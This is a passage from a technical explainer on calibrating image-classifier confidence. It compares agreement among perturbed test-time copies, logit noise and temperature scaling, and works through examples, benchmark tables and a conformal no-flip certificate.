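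Agreement ignores the size of the winning probability, so a copy where "wolf" gets 0.40 counts as much as one where it gets 0.97. Agreement and the averaged probability coincide on photograph B because the model puts nearly all its probability on one class for each copy. Some people average the logits instead of the probabilities, which would give "wolf" 0.70 on photograph B rather than 0.60.

### Sampling error and cost

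If software draws the changes at random, the agreement over 20 copies is only an estimate of the agreement over all the copies it could have drawn. The usual standard error of a proportion applies:

```
standard error = √( A · (1 − A) / N )
```

If 18 of 20 copies agree, the agreement rate A is 0.9 and its standard error is √(0.09 / 20), or about 0.067. Another draw of 20 could easily give 0.85 or 0.95. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would require 225 copies.

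The formula gives an error of zero when all 20 copies agree, which is too optimistic. If a share f of all possible copies would flip the prediction, the chance of seeing no flip in 20 draws is (1 − f)^20, which falls to 5% at f = 0.139. The 95% upper limit on the flip rate is therefore about 14%. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 copies without a flip, and lowering it below 1% takes 299 copies.

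With 20 copies, agreement can take only 21 values, so many photographs will have the same score. Averaged probabilities rarely tie, and are much less noisy when the copies give similar outputs. From the five copies in the table, the standard error of the averaged probability is about 0.01 for photograph A and about 0.2 for photograph B. If the changes come from a fixed list, the score has no sampling error of this kind, because it is the same every time.

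Scoring a photograph with N copies takes N + 1 runs of the network, including one on the original, while temperature scaling takes one. A graphics processor can run the copies as a batch, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Fitting weights to the changes can reduce it. When Shanmugam and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 37 of 128 altered versions received a weight above zero, so the other 91 didn't need to be run.

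### Better predictions or a measure of fragility

One can use the copies to try to improve accuracy, by replacing the original prediction with the class that has the highest average probability. Alternatively, one can keep the original prediction and use the copies only to judge how easily it changes. A set of copies may be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

Suppose the model's original answer is "wolf". Three perturbed copies give "wolf" 0.55 and "husky" 0.45, while two give "wolf" 0.05 and "husky" 0.95. Agreement with the original answer is 0.6, but the averaged prediction is "husky", with 0.65. Anyone who uses the averaged prediction needs a confidence score for "husky" rather than the agreement with "wolf".

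Bahat and Shakhnarovich kept the two uses apart in their 2020 paper. Their confidence is the averaged probability of the class predicted for the original image, and the average includes that image. They tested it with between 13 and 40 changes, mostly small shifts, mirrorings and rotations, which they had chosen for each dataset on a small labelled subset. On their scale from 0 to 100, the ranking of predictions improved in every case:

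| Dataset and network | Ordinary confidence | Averaged over copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, Wide ResNet | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 86.2 | 87.3 |

The appendix gives the same figures for error-detection AUROC, so 69.0 can be read as an AUROC of 0.690. Apart from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the gains are consistent but modest, between 1.1 and 1.4 points. A user who accepts a 1% error rate could rely on the ResNeXt for 818 more of 49,000 ImageNet images. On SVHN, the share of usable predictions at that error rate rose from 17% to 56%. Ordinary confidence had ranked the SVHN predictions unusually badly, which left far more room for improvement than on the other datasets.

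The contrast between using the copies to classify images and using them to measure confidence is also sharpest on SVHN. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich used the copies' predictions to choose the class, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.6%, probably because some of the changes shifted the digits by 14 pixels in an image only 32 pixels wide. The same copies were still very good for identifying which of the original predictions to distrust. On CIFAR-100, using the copies to choose the class raised accuracy from 74.4% to 75.8%.

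Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tried to account for the arbitrary choice of changes. They drew between 100 and 1,000 random resamples of each image's copies, computed a confidence from each, and ranked the images by the resulting scores. This raised the CIFAR-100 figure from 88.1 to 88.9 but lowered the SVHN figure from 83.9 to 81.2. Resampling treats the copies as independent, although they all come from one image. It also would not help when all the copies agree, since every resample of 20 agreeing copies agrees too.

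### When averaging turns right answers wrong

On ImageNet, averaging corrected more answers than it spoiled. Shanmugam and colleagues found that many of the spoiled answers were for photographs containing two objects that are both ImageNet classes, such as a piano and a trombone, or a plate and the guacamole on it. Cropping shifts predictions towards the smaller or off-centre object. This counts as a correction when the label names that object, but it can spoil a correct answer when the label names the other one.

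Averaging the predictions for 30 versions of each image raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 75.8% to 76.9%. With 128 versions and a wider range of changes, averaging lowered the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-100 from 74.4% to 73.4%. Taking the largest logit over all versions, instead of the mean, lowered it to 63.9%. A single version with a confident wrong answer can determine the largest logit, but has less influence on the mean.

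On the flower dataset, plain averaging raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, only from 90.3% to 90.5%, but fitting a weight for each combination of change and class raised it to 92.6%. On ImageNet, fitted weights did about as well as plain averaging. Fitting required labels, so Shanmugam and colleagues set aside half of each dataset's test images, about 25 per class on ImageNet, to fit the weights and choose between two versions of the method.

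### Weights that keep the original class

Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, rule out spoiled answers altogether. Their method mixes the network's prediction for the original image with a prediction computed from the copies:

```
p = (1 − ω) · p_original + ω · p_copies
```

To obtain p_copies, the method averages the logits for each kind of change, multiplies the averages by fitted weights, sums the results and applies the softmax. The mixing weight ω starts at a fitted upper limit. If the mixture predicts a different class from the original prediction, the method lowers ω in steps of 0.01 until the two agree. At ω = 0 only the original prediction remains, so the search always succeeds and the network's accuracy cannot change.

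Suppose the original prediction is 0.60 for "wolf" and 0.40 for "husky", the copies give 0.35 and 0.65, and the copies' weight ω can be at most 0.7. At ω = 0.7, "husky" would be ahead. The two classes tie at ω = 0.4, so the method stops at 0.39 and reports "wolf" with a confidence just over 0.50. If the copies had given "husky" 0.95, the method would have stopped at a smaller ω, but the confidence would still be just over 0.50. When the copies favor another class enough to change the prediction at the maximum weight, the confidence hardly reflects how strongly they favor it.

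The method has two versions. V-ATTA has one weight for each kind of change, and M-ATTA has one for each pair of change and class. With four kinds of change and 100 classes, V-ATTA has 5 parameters and M-ATTA has 401, including the upper limit on ω in each. Conde and colleagues fitted the parameters on 1,000 labelled validation images by minimizing the NLL. They used the same images to choose among eight combinations of flips, crops, and changes in brightness and contrast.

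Temperature scaling used the same 1,000 labels. The table compares the methods on a ResNet-50, the only architecture tested, and each cell gives the ECE and then the Brier score. AID is a set of aerial photographs. In the last two rows, the test images differ from the validation images. One set has added noise and blur, and the other contains aerial photographs from a different collection.

| Test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | V-ATTA | M-ATTA |
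|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7%, 0.093 | 1.2%, 0.086 | 1.3%, 0.079 | 0.9%, 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.3%, 0.406 | 2.4%, 0.377 | 1.9%, 0.358 | 2.7%, 0.373 |
| AID | 3.1%, 0.107 | 3.0%, 0.107 | 2.2%, 0.065 | 2.3%, 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and blur | 31.3%, 0.701 | 22.4%, 0.626 | 20.5%, 0.602 | 20.6%, 0.596 |
| Other aerial collection | 30.6%, 0.747 | 20.0%, 0.685 | 19.0%, 0.673 | 20.6%, 0.687 |

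The new methods have only slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling, and each does worse than it in at least one comparison. The Brier score improves more clearly on the unshifted images, by about 40% on AID. None of the methods in the table changes the predicted class, so this improvement must come from the probabilities. Because the differences in ECE are so small, it probably reflects better separation of correct predictions from incorrect ones. On shifted test images, every method remained badly overconfident.

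M-ATTA had too many weights to fit well with 1,000 labels. It beat V-ATTA on the validation images of all three datasets, but V-ATTA had the better Brier score on the CIFAR test images. M-ATTA overtook V-ATTA on CIFAR-10 with roughly 2,500 to 4,000 validation images, but was still behind on CIFAR-100 with 5,000. Conde and colleagues did not test the simpler method of averaging the copies' predictions and then fitting one temperature. They also did not test agreement itself, which Kalita and Singh compared with ordinary confidence in 2026.

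### Pixel by pixel, and what kind of uncertainty

Segmentation software classifies every pixel of an image, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue, so it needs a confidence for each pixel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, flip, rotate and rescale a scan, add faint noise, and run the network on each version. They then undo the flips, rotations and rescaling in the outputs so that the pixels line up again. Each pixel now has one label per copy, and the entropy of these votes is its uncertainty:

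```
H_i = −Σ_m f_im log f_im
```

Here f_im is the share of copies that give pixel i the label m. If 18 of 20 copies give a pixel one label and the other 2 give it a second label, the entropy is 0.33, and it falls to 0 when all 20 agree. Wang and colleagues preferred entropy to variance because variance poorly describes a distribution with several separate peaks.

They compared the method with dropout at test time, which switches off random parts of the network on each run and leaves the image unchanged. On scans of fetal brains and brain tumours, the copies produced fewer confident errors than dropout did. The accuracy of the combined prediction stopped improving at about 20 copies for the fetal brains and 40 for the tumours, but a pixel's agreement is still imprecise at that point. With 40 copies, an agreement of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.047.

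*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports a similar advantage on retinal vessels. The variance over six versions of each image, including the original, detected wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for 30 dropout runs. The comparison isn't quite clean, because it uses variance for the copies and mutual information for dropout. The paper also multiplies the variance by one minus the confidence, so that a pixel scores high only if it is unstable and close to the decision boundary. Sending the highest-scoring 12% of pixels to a human removed 55% of the errors.

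Wang and colleagues claim that their method measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the data, such as noise or a blurred boundary, that further training would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model, which more training examples could reduce. Wang and colleagues reason that a scan is one of many the machine could have taken of the same patient, in other positions and with other noise. In their view, the copies sample these possibilities while the network stays fixed, so the spread in predictions must come from the image.

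But the network's response to a rotation also depends on what it has learned. One that had learned to ignore rotation completely would give every rotated copy the same answer, however ambiguous the scan. More training could produce such a network, which suggests that the spread reflects the model's ignorance. A standard decomposition makes the distinction precise:

```
entropy of the average = average entropy of the copies + mutual information
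```

In this scheme, the average entropy represents data uncertainty, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement, represents model uncertainty. For photograph A in the table above, the average entropy is 1.057 and the mutual information is 0.001. For photograph B, they are 0.323 and 0.429. The entropy of the votes, which Wang and colleagues use, is 0 for A and 0.67 for B, so it reflects the disagreement but not the ambiguity in A.

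Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *ValUES*. They checked for data uncertainty by comparing each uncertainty map with the disagreement among several annotators, and for model uncertainty by measuring how well a score picked out images unlike the training data. The mutual information from altered copies behaved much like that from an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and often did better than dropout. They concluded that, contrary to the claim, altered copies are best suited to measuring model uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty separated well on artificial shapes, but only partly on lung scans and street scenes.

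Later work has mostly questioned the distinction rather than retested the claim. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) argues that altered copies probably miss some data uncertainty, such as disagreement between human raters, but does not test this. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods on three medical datasets with four or five annotators per image, and found that the two kinds of uncertainty were still mixed together. They list altered copies as a method for data uncertainty but did not include them in the experiments. They also criticise *ValUES* for simulating ambiguity in street scenes by flipping labels at random. This objection does not apply to its lung scans, which four radiologists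 had annotated.

*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) gives a practical reason for the mixing. A poor scan is harder to read, which is data uncertainty, but it also differs from the training scans, which can make the programs in an ensemble disagree. The 2024 test therefore remains the most direct evidence, and it goes against Wang and colleagues. Low agreement is a reason to distrust a prediction, but it doesn't show that the image itself is ambiguous.

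### Why 0.9 is not a 90% chance

Agreement is the share of copies whose predictions match the original prediction, which may itself be wrong. So although it lies between 0 and 1 like a probability, it doesn't measure how likely the network is to be right. Suppose the network labels a photograph "wolf" and gives 18 of 20 copies the same label. The agreement is 0.9 whatever the animal is, but the network is right on 90% of the copies if it is a wolf and on at most 10% if it is a husky.

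Agreement also falls as the changes get stronger, although the original prediction is no less likely to be right. To turn an agreement of 0.9 into a probability, one has to collect labelled photographs that score 0.9 under the same changes at the same strength, and count how many the network got right. If it got 150 out of 200 right, an agreement of 0.9 means it has about a 75% chance of being right on photographs of that kind.

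## Why noise strength acts like a temperature

Perturbing a photograph is expensive because the network has to run again on every copy. Tao and colleagues also tested a much cheaper version of their method, which perturbs the logits instead. The network runs once, on the unaltered photograph. Software then adds a separate random number to each logit, notes which class has the highest total, and repeats this many times with new random numbers. The share of draws that a class wins becomes its probability:

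```
p_k = (1/N) Σ_n [ k = argmax_j ( z_j + s · ε_nj ) ]
```

Here z_j is the original logit of class j, ε_nj is random noise of a standard size, s is the noise strength and N is the number of draws. The argmax picks the class with the largest total.

Suppose the logits for the husky photograph are again 6 for wolf, 2 for husky and 1 for fox. One draw of noise might add −1.5, 1.8 and 0.4, which gives 4.5, 3.8 and 1.4, so "wolf" wins. The next might add −2.6, 2.1 and 0.3, which gives 3.4, 4.1 and 1.3, so "husky" wins. If "wolf" wins 900 of 1,000 draws, its confidence is 0.90.

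The extra computation is small. With 1,000 classes, 1,000 draws take a million random numbers, while a ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications to process one ImageNet photograph. An engineer can therefore use far more draws than image copies, which reduces sampling error. With 1,000 draws, the standard error at a confidence of 0.9 is below 0.01.

But the draws contain no new information about the photograph. The confidence depends only on the original logits and the noise setting, just as temperature scaling depends only on the logits and T. Two photographs with the same logits therefore get the same confidence, apart from sampling error, even if a slight crop would change the network's answer for only one of them.

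### Strength and temperature

The noise strength does the same job as the temperature, whatever kind of noise one uses. Dividing all the noisy logits by s doesn't change which is largest, so

```
argmax_j ( z_j + s · ε_j ) = argmax_j ( z_j / s + ε_j )
```

Doubling the noise therefore has the same effect as halving every logit and leaving the noise unchanged. Temperature scaling also divides the logits, by T instead of s, but it then applies the softmax, while the noise method counts how often each class wins. The kind of noise determines the curve that replaces the softmax, and the noise strength stretches that curve as a temperature would.

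Very weak and very strong noise act like very low and very high temperatures. With almost no noise the original class wins every draw, and with overwhelming noise all classes win equally often. At intermediate noise levels, the class with the largest logit wins most often in the long run, because every logit receives the same kind of noise. With few draws and a small margin, another class can win more often by chance. An engineer can keep the prediction unchanged by always reporting the original class and its share of wins.

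### Gumbel noise gives the softmax exactly

With Gumbel noise, the curve is the softmax itself. The Gumbel distribution produces large positive values more often than large negative ones. A sample at scale T is −T · log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, describe how programmers use this noise to pick a random class with the softmax probabilities. They add Gumbel noise to the logits and take the class with the largest total. Huijben and colleagues also show that the scale of the noise multiplies the temperature. If the logits start at temperature 1, noise of scale T gives

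```
P(class k wins) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

One can prove this by turning the draw into a race. Let v_k be the noisy logit of class k, and let t_k = exp(−v_k / T). The class with the largest noisy logit has the smallest t_k, so it finishes first. Inserting the formula for Gumbel noise gives

```
t_k = exp(−z_k / T) · (−log u_k)
```

The second factor, −log u_k, follows the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that occurs randomly at a constant rate. Multiplying it by exp(−z_k / T) changes the rate from 1 to exp(z_k / T). When several such events are independent, the probability that a given one comes first is its share of the total rate. For example, if red buses arrive randomly six times an hour on average and blue ones twice an hour, the next bus is red with probability 6/8. Class k's share of the total rate is its softmax probability at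 temperature T.

For the husky photograph at T = 2, the rates are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, so the classes win with probabilities 0.821, 0.111 and 0.067. Temperature scaling with T = 2 gives the same probabilities. With Gumbel noise, there is no need to sample the noise, because the softmax gives the exact probabilities.

### Gaussian and uniform noise

With two classes, "wolf" loses a draw if the noise on "husky" exceeds the noise on "wolf" by more than the margin. One therefore needs the distribution of the difference between two random numbers. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the difference is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√2. For uniform noise between −a and +a, the difference has a triangular distribution between −2a and +2a. With a margin of m, the original class then wins with probability

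```
Gaussian:  Φ( m / (s√2) )
uniform:   1 − (2a − m)² / (8a²)   if m < 2a
           1                       if m ≥ 2a
```

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Statisticians use the same curve in the probit model, an alternative to logistic regression for outcomes with two values. For a margin of 4, the formulas give:

| Method | Confidence |
|---|---|
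| Temperature 2, or Gumbel noise of scale 2 | 0.881 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 2 | 0.921 |
| Uniform noise, ±3 | 0.944 |
| Uniform noise, ±2 | 1 |

The last value is exactly 1 for any number of draws. Uniform noise of ±2 can lower one logit by at most 2 and raise the other by at most 2, so it cannot overcome a margin of 4.

Part of the variation in the table comes from the choice of strengths. With only two classes, agreement under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 times T stays within 0.01 of the temperature-scaled confidence at every margin. The next table compares temperature 2 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2.4 and uniform noise of ±4.

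| Margin | Temperature 2 | Gaussian, 2.4 | Uniform, ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 | 1 |

Up to a margin of 4, the columns show nearly the same confidences. At a margin of 12, temperature scaling implies about one error in 400 predictions, Gaussian noise about one in 5,000, and uniform noise none. Gaussian and uniform noise therefore act like a temperature that falls as the margin grows. Matching the uniform-noise confidences in the last column with a softmax would require a temperature of 2.06 at a margin of 4, 1.75 at a margin of 6, and 0 at margins of 8 or more.

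The close match disappears when there are many classes. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a logit of 8 and the other 999 have a logit of 0. The softmax at temperature 1 gives the top class a confidence of only 0.749, because the small probabilities of the other 999 add up. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, which closely matches temperature 1 for two classes, gives it more than 0.998. The noise very rarely closes a gap of 8, even with 999 rivals. Real logits are less extreme, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, noise and temperature scaling can still assign quite different confidences to the same photograph.

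### Noise on the input and the true probability

Tao and colleagues tested the idea behind their method on an artificial two-class problem whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions. Unlike with photographs, the true probability of each class is known at every point. Agreement among perturbed copies had an error of 0.3%, compared with 0.57% for estimates based on the accuracy of confidence bins.

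Agreement can come this close only if the noise has the right strength. Suppose each input is a single number x. One class centres on +1 and the other on −1, both are equally common, and both have standard deviation σ. The best classifier checks only whether x is positive. For a positive x, the true probability that it is right, and its agreement under Gaussian input noise of standard deviation s, are

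```
true probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x / σ²))
agreement        = Φ( x / s )
```

These are the logistic and probit curves again, and they nearly coincide when s is about 0.85σ². With σ = 1, the classifier is right with probability 0.881 at x = 1. Agreement at that point is 0.880 with noise of s = 0.85, but 0.9996 with s = 0.3 and 0.631 with s = 3.

Now let the classes overlap more, with σ = 2. The best classifier still checks whether x is positive, so with noise of 0.85 the agreement at x = 1 is still 0.880, but the true probability has fallen to 0.622. Agreement doesn't register the drop because the classifier's answers to the copies have not changed. Matching the true probability requires raising the noise to about 3.4, and choosing that value requires knowing how much the classes overlap. This artificial problem is also unusually easy because one noise strength works at every x. If the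 classes overlapped more in some regions than in others, no single strength would be right everywhere.

For a linear classifier, Gaussian noise on the input is equivalent to Gaussian noise on the logits, because the margin changes at a constant rate as the input changes. In the same example with σ = 1, a calibrated classifier has a margin of 2x, so input noise with a standard deviation of 0.85 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7 to the margin. Adding independent noise of standard deviation 1.2 to each of the two logits has the same effect, and this amount of noise approximates a temperature of 1.

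If training makes a network overconfident by doubling all its logits without moving the boundary between the classes, the logit noise has to double to keep the confidence the same, just as the temperature would. The input noise can stay the same, because agreement on altered inputs depends on where the boundary lies, not on the size of the logits. In a deep network, the margin also changes faster around some inputs than around others, so the same input noise corresponds to different amounts of logit noise for different photographs. Logit noise of fixed strength cannot reproduce this variation.

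### Benchmark results

Tao and colleagues got a much lower ECE by adding noise to the logits than by temperature scaling, even though the noise adds no information. The last column of the table comes from a later method in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which uses no noise and sets a temperature for each input from its margin.

| Test images and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Noise on logits | Temperature from margin |
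|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.78% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 5.71% | 1.25% | 1.37% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.61% | 3.61% | 1.66% | 0.48% |

The papers on the two methods share several researchers, and their uncorrected ECEs differ by at most 0.01 points, so the columns are comparable. On the CIFAR datasets the methods perform about equally. The gap between 1.25% and 1.37% on CIFAR-100 means little, since Guo, Tao and colleagues report 0.99% for the same method and architecture in another comparison. On ImageNet the version without noise is clearly better.

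The method of Guo, Tao and colleagues computes the temperature from the margin, using a small network with 49 fitted numbers. With two classes, counting wins under noise is a special case of this method, because the confidence depends only on the margin and any confidence above one half corresponds to some temperature. The noise method has one fitted number, and the kind of noise determines how the temperature falls as the margin grows.

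With more than two classes, the margin limits the temperature to a range instead of determining it exactly. To turn a margin of 4 into a confidence of 0.8, the temperature must lie between 1.92 and 2.89 if there are three classes, and between 0.48 and 2.89 if there are 1,000. The largest logit on its own does not limit the temperature. On the ViT-B/16, the small network used by Guo, Tao and colleagues gave an ECE of 0.48% when its input was the margin, 0.75% when it was the confidence, and 0.97% when it was all 1,000 logits.

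The ImageNet transformer also shows why a temperature that falls with the margin can help. Guo, Tao and colleagues found that, among its predictions with similar confidence, those with larger margins tended to be more underconfident. A single temperature high enough for the small margins lowers confidence too much for the large ones. Gaussian and uniform noise keep confidence at large margins closer to 1, which probably explains part of their advantage here.

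Another single-run correction also did better than temperature scaling. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2024) caps the network's last-layer feature values at one fitted threshold. This reduced the ECE of the ResNet-50 to 1.10% on CIFAR-10 and 3.98% on CIFAR-100. Capping the logits instead gave an ECE of 1.21% on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy from 95.05% to 94.62%. Neither version uses noise or copies, so a lower ECE than temperature scaling is not in itself evidence that agreement captures anything new.

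### What the settings were fitted to

The comparison with temperature scaling also favours the noise method in one respect. Tao and colleagues chose the kind and strength of noise by minimising ECE on labelled validation images, although they present the method as needing no labels. They then used the same measure to compare the methods on the test images. They say that the temperature for temperature scaling came from a validation set, but they don't say what they minimised to find it.

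The temperatures in the noise paper were probably fitted by minimising the NLL. In their paper on feature clipping, which appeared in the same month, Tao, Dong and Xu state that they fitted every temperature this way on validation data. They report ECEs of 1.39% and 5.72% for temperature scaling with the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The corresponding figures in the noise paper are 1.38% and 5.71%, and such a close match would be unlikely if its temperatures had been fitted with a different objective.

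On CIFAR-100, the choice of objective matters a lot. For a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy and the same uncorrected ECE of 17.52%, searching for the temperature with the lowest validation ECE gives a temperature of 2.1 and a test ECE of 3.42%. This is about halfway between the results for ordinary temperature scaling (5.71%) and the noise method (1.25%). On CIFAR-10, the same search gives 1.35%, hardly better than 1.38%.

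Guo, Tao and colleagues provide a similar check on ImageNet. They fitted a single temperature with six objectives, including two smoothed versions of ECE that spread each prediction over neighbouring bins. These are the test ECEs for a single temperature and for their margin-based method, with the better of the two smoothed objectives in the last column.

| Network and method | Fitted to NLL | Fitted to Brier score | Fitted to smoothed ECE |
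|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, single temperature | 2.04% | 2.31% | 2.12% |
| ResNet-50, temperature from margin | 0.93% | 1.38% | 0.52% |
| ViT-B/16, single temperature | 3.73% | 3.11% | 3.08% |
| ViT-B/16, temperature from margin | 3.62% | 0.80% | 0.48% |

Changing the objective lowered the single temperature's ECE by only 0.65 points on the ViT-B/16 and not at all on the ResNet-50. The noise method's advantage on the ViT-B/16 was 1.95 points, so the objective explains perhaps a third of it, and the rest must come mainly from the shape of the curve. The more flexible method depends much more on its objective. On the ViT-B/16, it was hardly better than a single temperature when fitted to the NLL, but far better when fitted to the smoothed ECE.

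The NLL can even fall while the ECE rises. Guo, Tao and colleagues trained their margin-based method on a ViT-B/32 by minimising the NLL and tracked both scores on test images. The NLL fell throughout the 80 passes over the data, but the ECE started rising after the thirtieth. From then until the end, the NLL fell by 15% and the ECE rose by 8%. The NLL also depends on how well the method separates easy inputs from hard ones, which the ECE does not measure. Better separation can lower the NLL by more than worse calibration raises it.

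### Why the log-likelihood gets worse

The noise method did worse on NLL, despite its low ECE. Counting wins can give the correct class a probability of exactly 0, which makes the NLL infinite. For the husky photograph, "wolf" has a margin of 4, so it wins every draw under uniform noise of ±2. The method therefore gives "wolf" a probability of 1 and the correct class, "husky", a probability of 0.

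Software usually avoids the infinity by replacing 0 with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹². The loss on the husky photograph is then 27.6, compared with 2.2 for temperature scaling at T = 2. One such photograph among 1,000 raises the average NLL by 0.028, which is noticeable for an accurate network.

The same mistake barely changes ECE. If 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 1 and three of them are wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is only 0.3 percentage points. An engineer who chooses the noise strength by ECE therefore has little reason to avoid settings that produce many confidences of exactly 1. These settings also erase differences among the safest predictions, because every prediction whose margin exceeds the range of the noise gets the same score.

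Gaussian noise has no such limit, but a finite number of draws can still produce zeros. If the correct class wins one draw in 1,000 on average, it has a 37% chance of winning none of 1,000 draws. More draws reduce this problem, but they don't help with uniform noise once the margin exceeds the noise's range.

One way to rule out zeros is to add a small fraction of a win to every class before dividing. With 1,000 classes the fraction has to be very small, because adding a whole win to each class would halve the confidence of a class that had won all 1,000 draws. Another way is to apply the softmax to the noisy logits and average the probabilities, which Tao and colleagues also tested. For two classes and a margin of 4, this gives an average confidence of 0.951 with uniform noise of ±2, compared with 1 from counting wins. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, it gives 0.884, compared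 with 0.921 from counting wins.

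## What agreement reveals that a single prediction does not

Suppose a network that distinguishes only wolves from huskies labels two photographs "wolf", each with a confidence of 0.95. With two classes, equal confidence means an equal logit margin, here 2.94, so temperature scaling gives both photographs the same adjusted confidence. At a temperature of 2, that confidence is 0.81. However, when the network is run on 20 perturbed copies of each photograph, it labels all 20 copies of the first "wolf" but only 12 copies of the second.

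The difference is too large to be sampling error, so the second prediction is more fragile, but it may be no more likely to be wrong. A correct prediction can be fragile because the animal is small or half hidden. The network can also give the same wrong answer on every copy because they all contain the same misleading snow. Agreement helps here only if, among photographs with a confidence of 0.95, the network is right more often on those with high agreement. If it is right equally often whether agreement is high or low, the 20 extra runs per photograph don't help the engineer decide which answers to trust.

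### How far the logits must move

Kalita and Singh first consider how far the logits must move before a perturbed copy of the photograph can change class. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits, one per class, and let ‖Δ‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the copy receives a different class from the original, the original margin m was at most √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The proof takes three lines. Let c be the original class, j the class that wins on the copy, and z the original logits.

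```
the copy changes class:   z_j + Δ_j ≥ z_c + Δ_c
rearranged:               z_c − z_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_c
therefore:                m ≤ z_c − z_j ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_c| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖
```

The margin is the gap between the logits of class c and its closest competing class, so it cannot exceed the gap between c and j. The last step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal, and that sum is √2 times the square root of their sum of squares. Changes in the other logits can only increase ‖Δ‖.

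In the earlier example, the logits are 6 for wolf, 2 for husky and 1 for fox. The margin is 4, so the logits must move a distance of at least 4/√2, or 2.83, for the prediction to flip. The shortest movement that reaches a tie lowers the wolf logit by 2 and raises the husky logit by 2. A longer movement does not always cause a flip. If all three logits rise by 3, they move a distance of 5.2, but the probabilities stay the same.

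### When agreement adds nothing

Anyone who knows the original logits and their movement on each copy can work out the agreement. A single run already provides the original logits, so any new information has to come from the movements. Whether they contain any depends on how correct and wrong predictions differ. By Bayes' rule,

```
P(correct | z, Δ) = P(correct | z) · P(Δ | correct, z) / P(Δ | z)
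```

If, among inputs with the same logits, the movements follow the same distribution whether the prediction is correct or wrong, the fraction equals 1, and knowing Δ does not change the probability of being correct. No score computed from the copies can then have a higher error-detection AUROC than the best score computed from the original logits.

Kalita and Singh tested this condition on 28 combinations of network and dataset, with three random seeds each, for a total of 84 runs. They sorted the 1,000 test images of each run into ten groups by margin and checked whether the logits of wrong predictions moved further than those of correct ones within a group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Agreement did slightly better within the groups, at 0.535. Adding both measures to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

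On this evidence, the two photographs with a confidence of 0.95 are about equally likely to be wolves. The prediction for the second flips more often because its logits moved further, or in a less favourable direction, but such movements were almost as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones.

The test used only groups with at least five correct and five wrong predictions, which left out most groups with large margins because they contain very few errors. Confident errors are often the ones an engineer most wants to find, so a separate check covered predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 images and 15 errors per run. Agreement detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.508, no better than guessing, while the margin scored 0.773.

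### A no-flip certificate without labels

The engineer can use the same inequality to predict which new images will not flip, without making copies of them. She first makes the six copies of each image in an unlabelled set and records the largest movement among each image's copies, multiplied by √2. She then picks a limit β, such as 5%, and sets a threshold so that about a share β of the recorded values exceed it. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. She runs each new image once and certifies it if its margin exceeds the threshold.

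If a certified image flips, its own largest movement times √2 must have exceeded the threshold. For a new image from the same source as the collected ones, the chance of such a large movement is at most β. The procedure is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from the rank of a new example among earlier ones. These are the average results over the 84 runs:

| Limit β | Images certified | Certified but flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, other images |
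|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | less than 0.01% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its limit. At β = 5%, 0.3% of images in the worst run were certified and flipped. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 5% is a share of all images, not of certified images. If only 23.2% of images are certified, up to about a fifth of those could flip without exceeding the limit. In the experiments, about one certified image in a thousand flipped.

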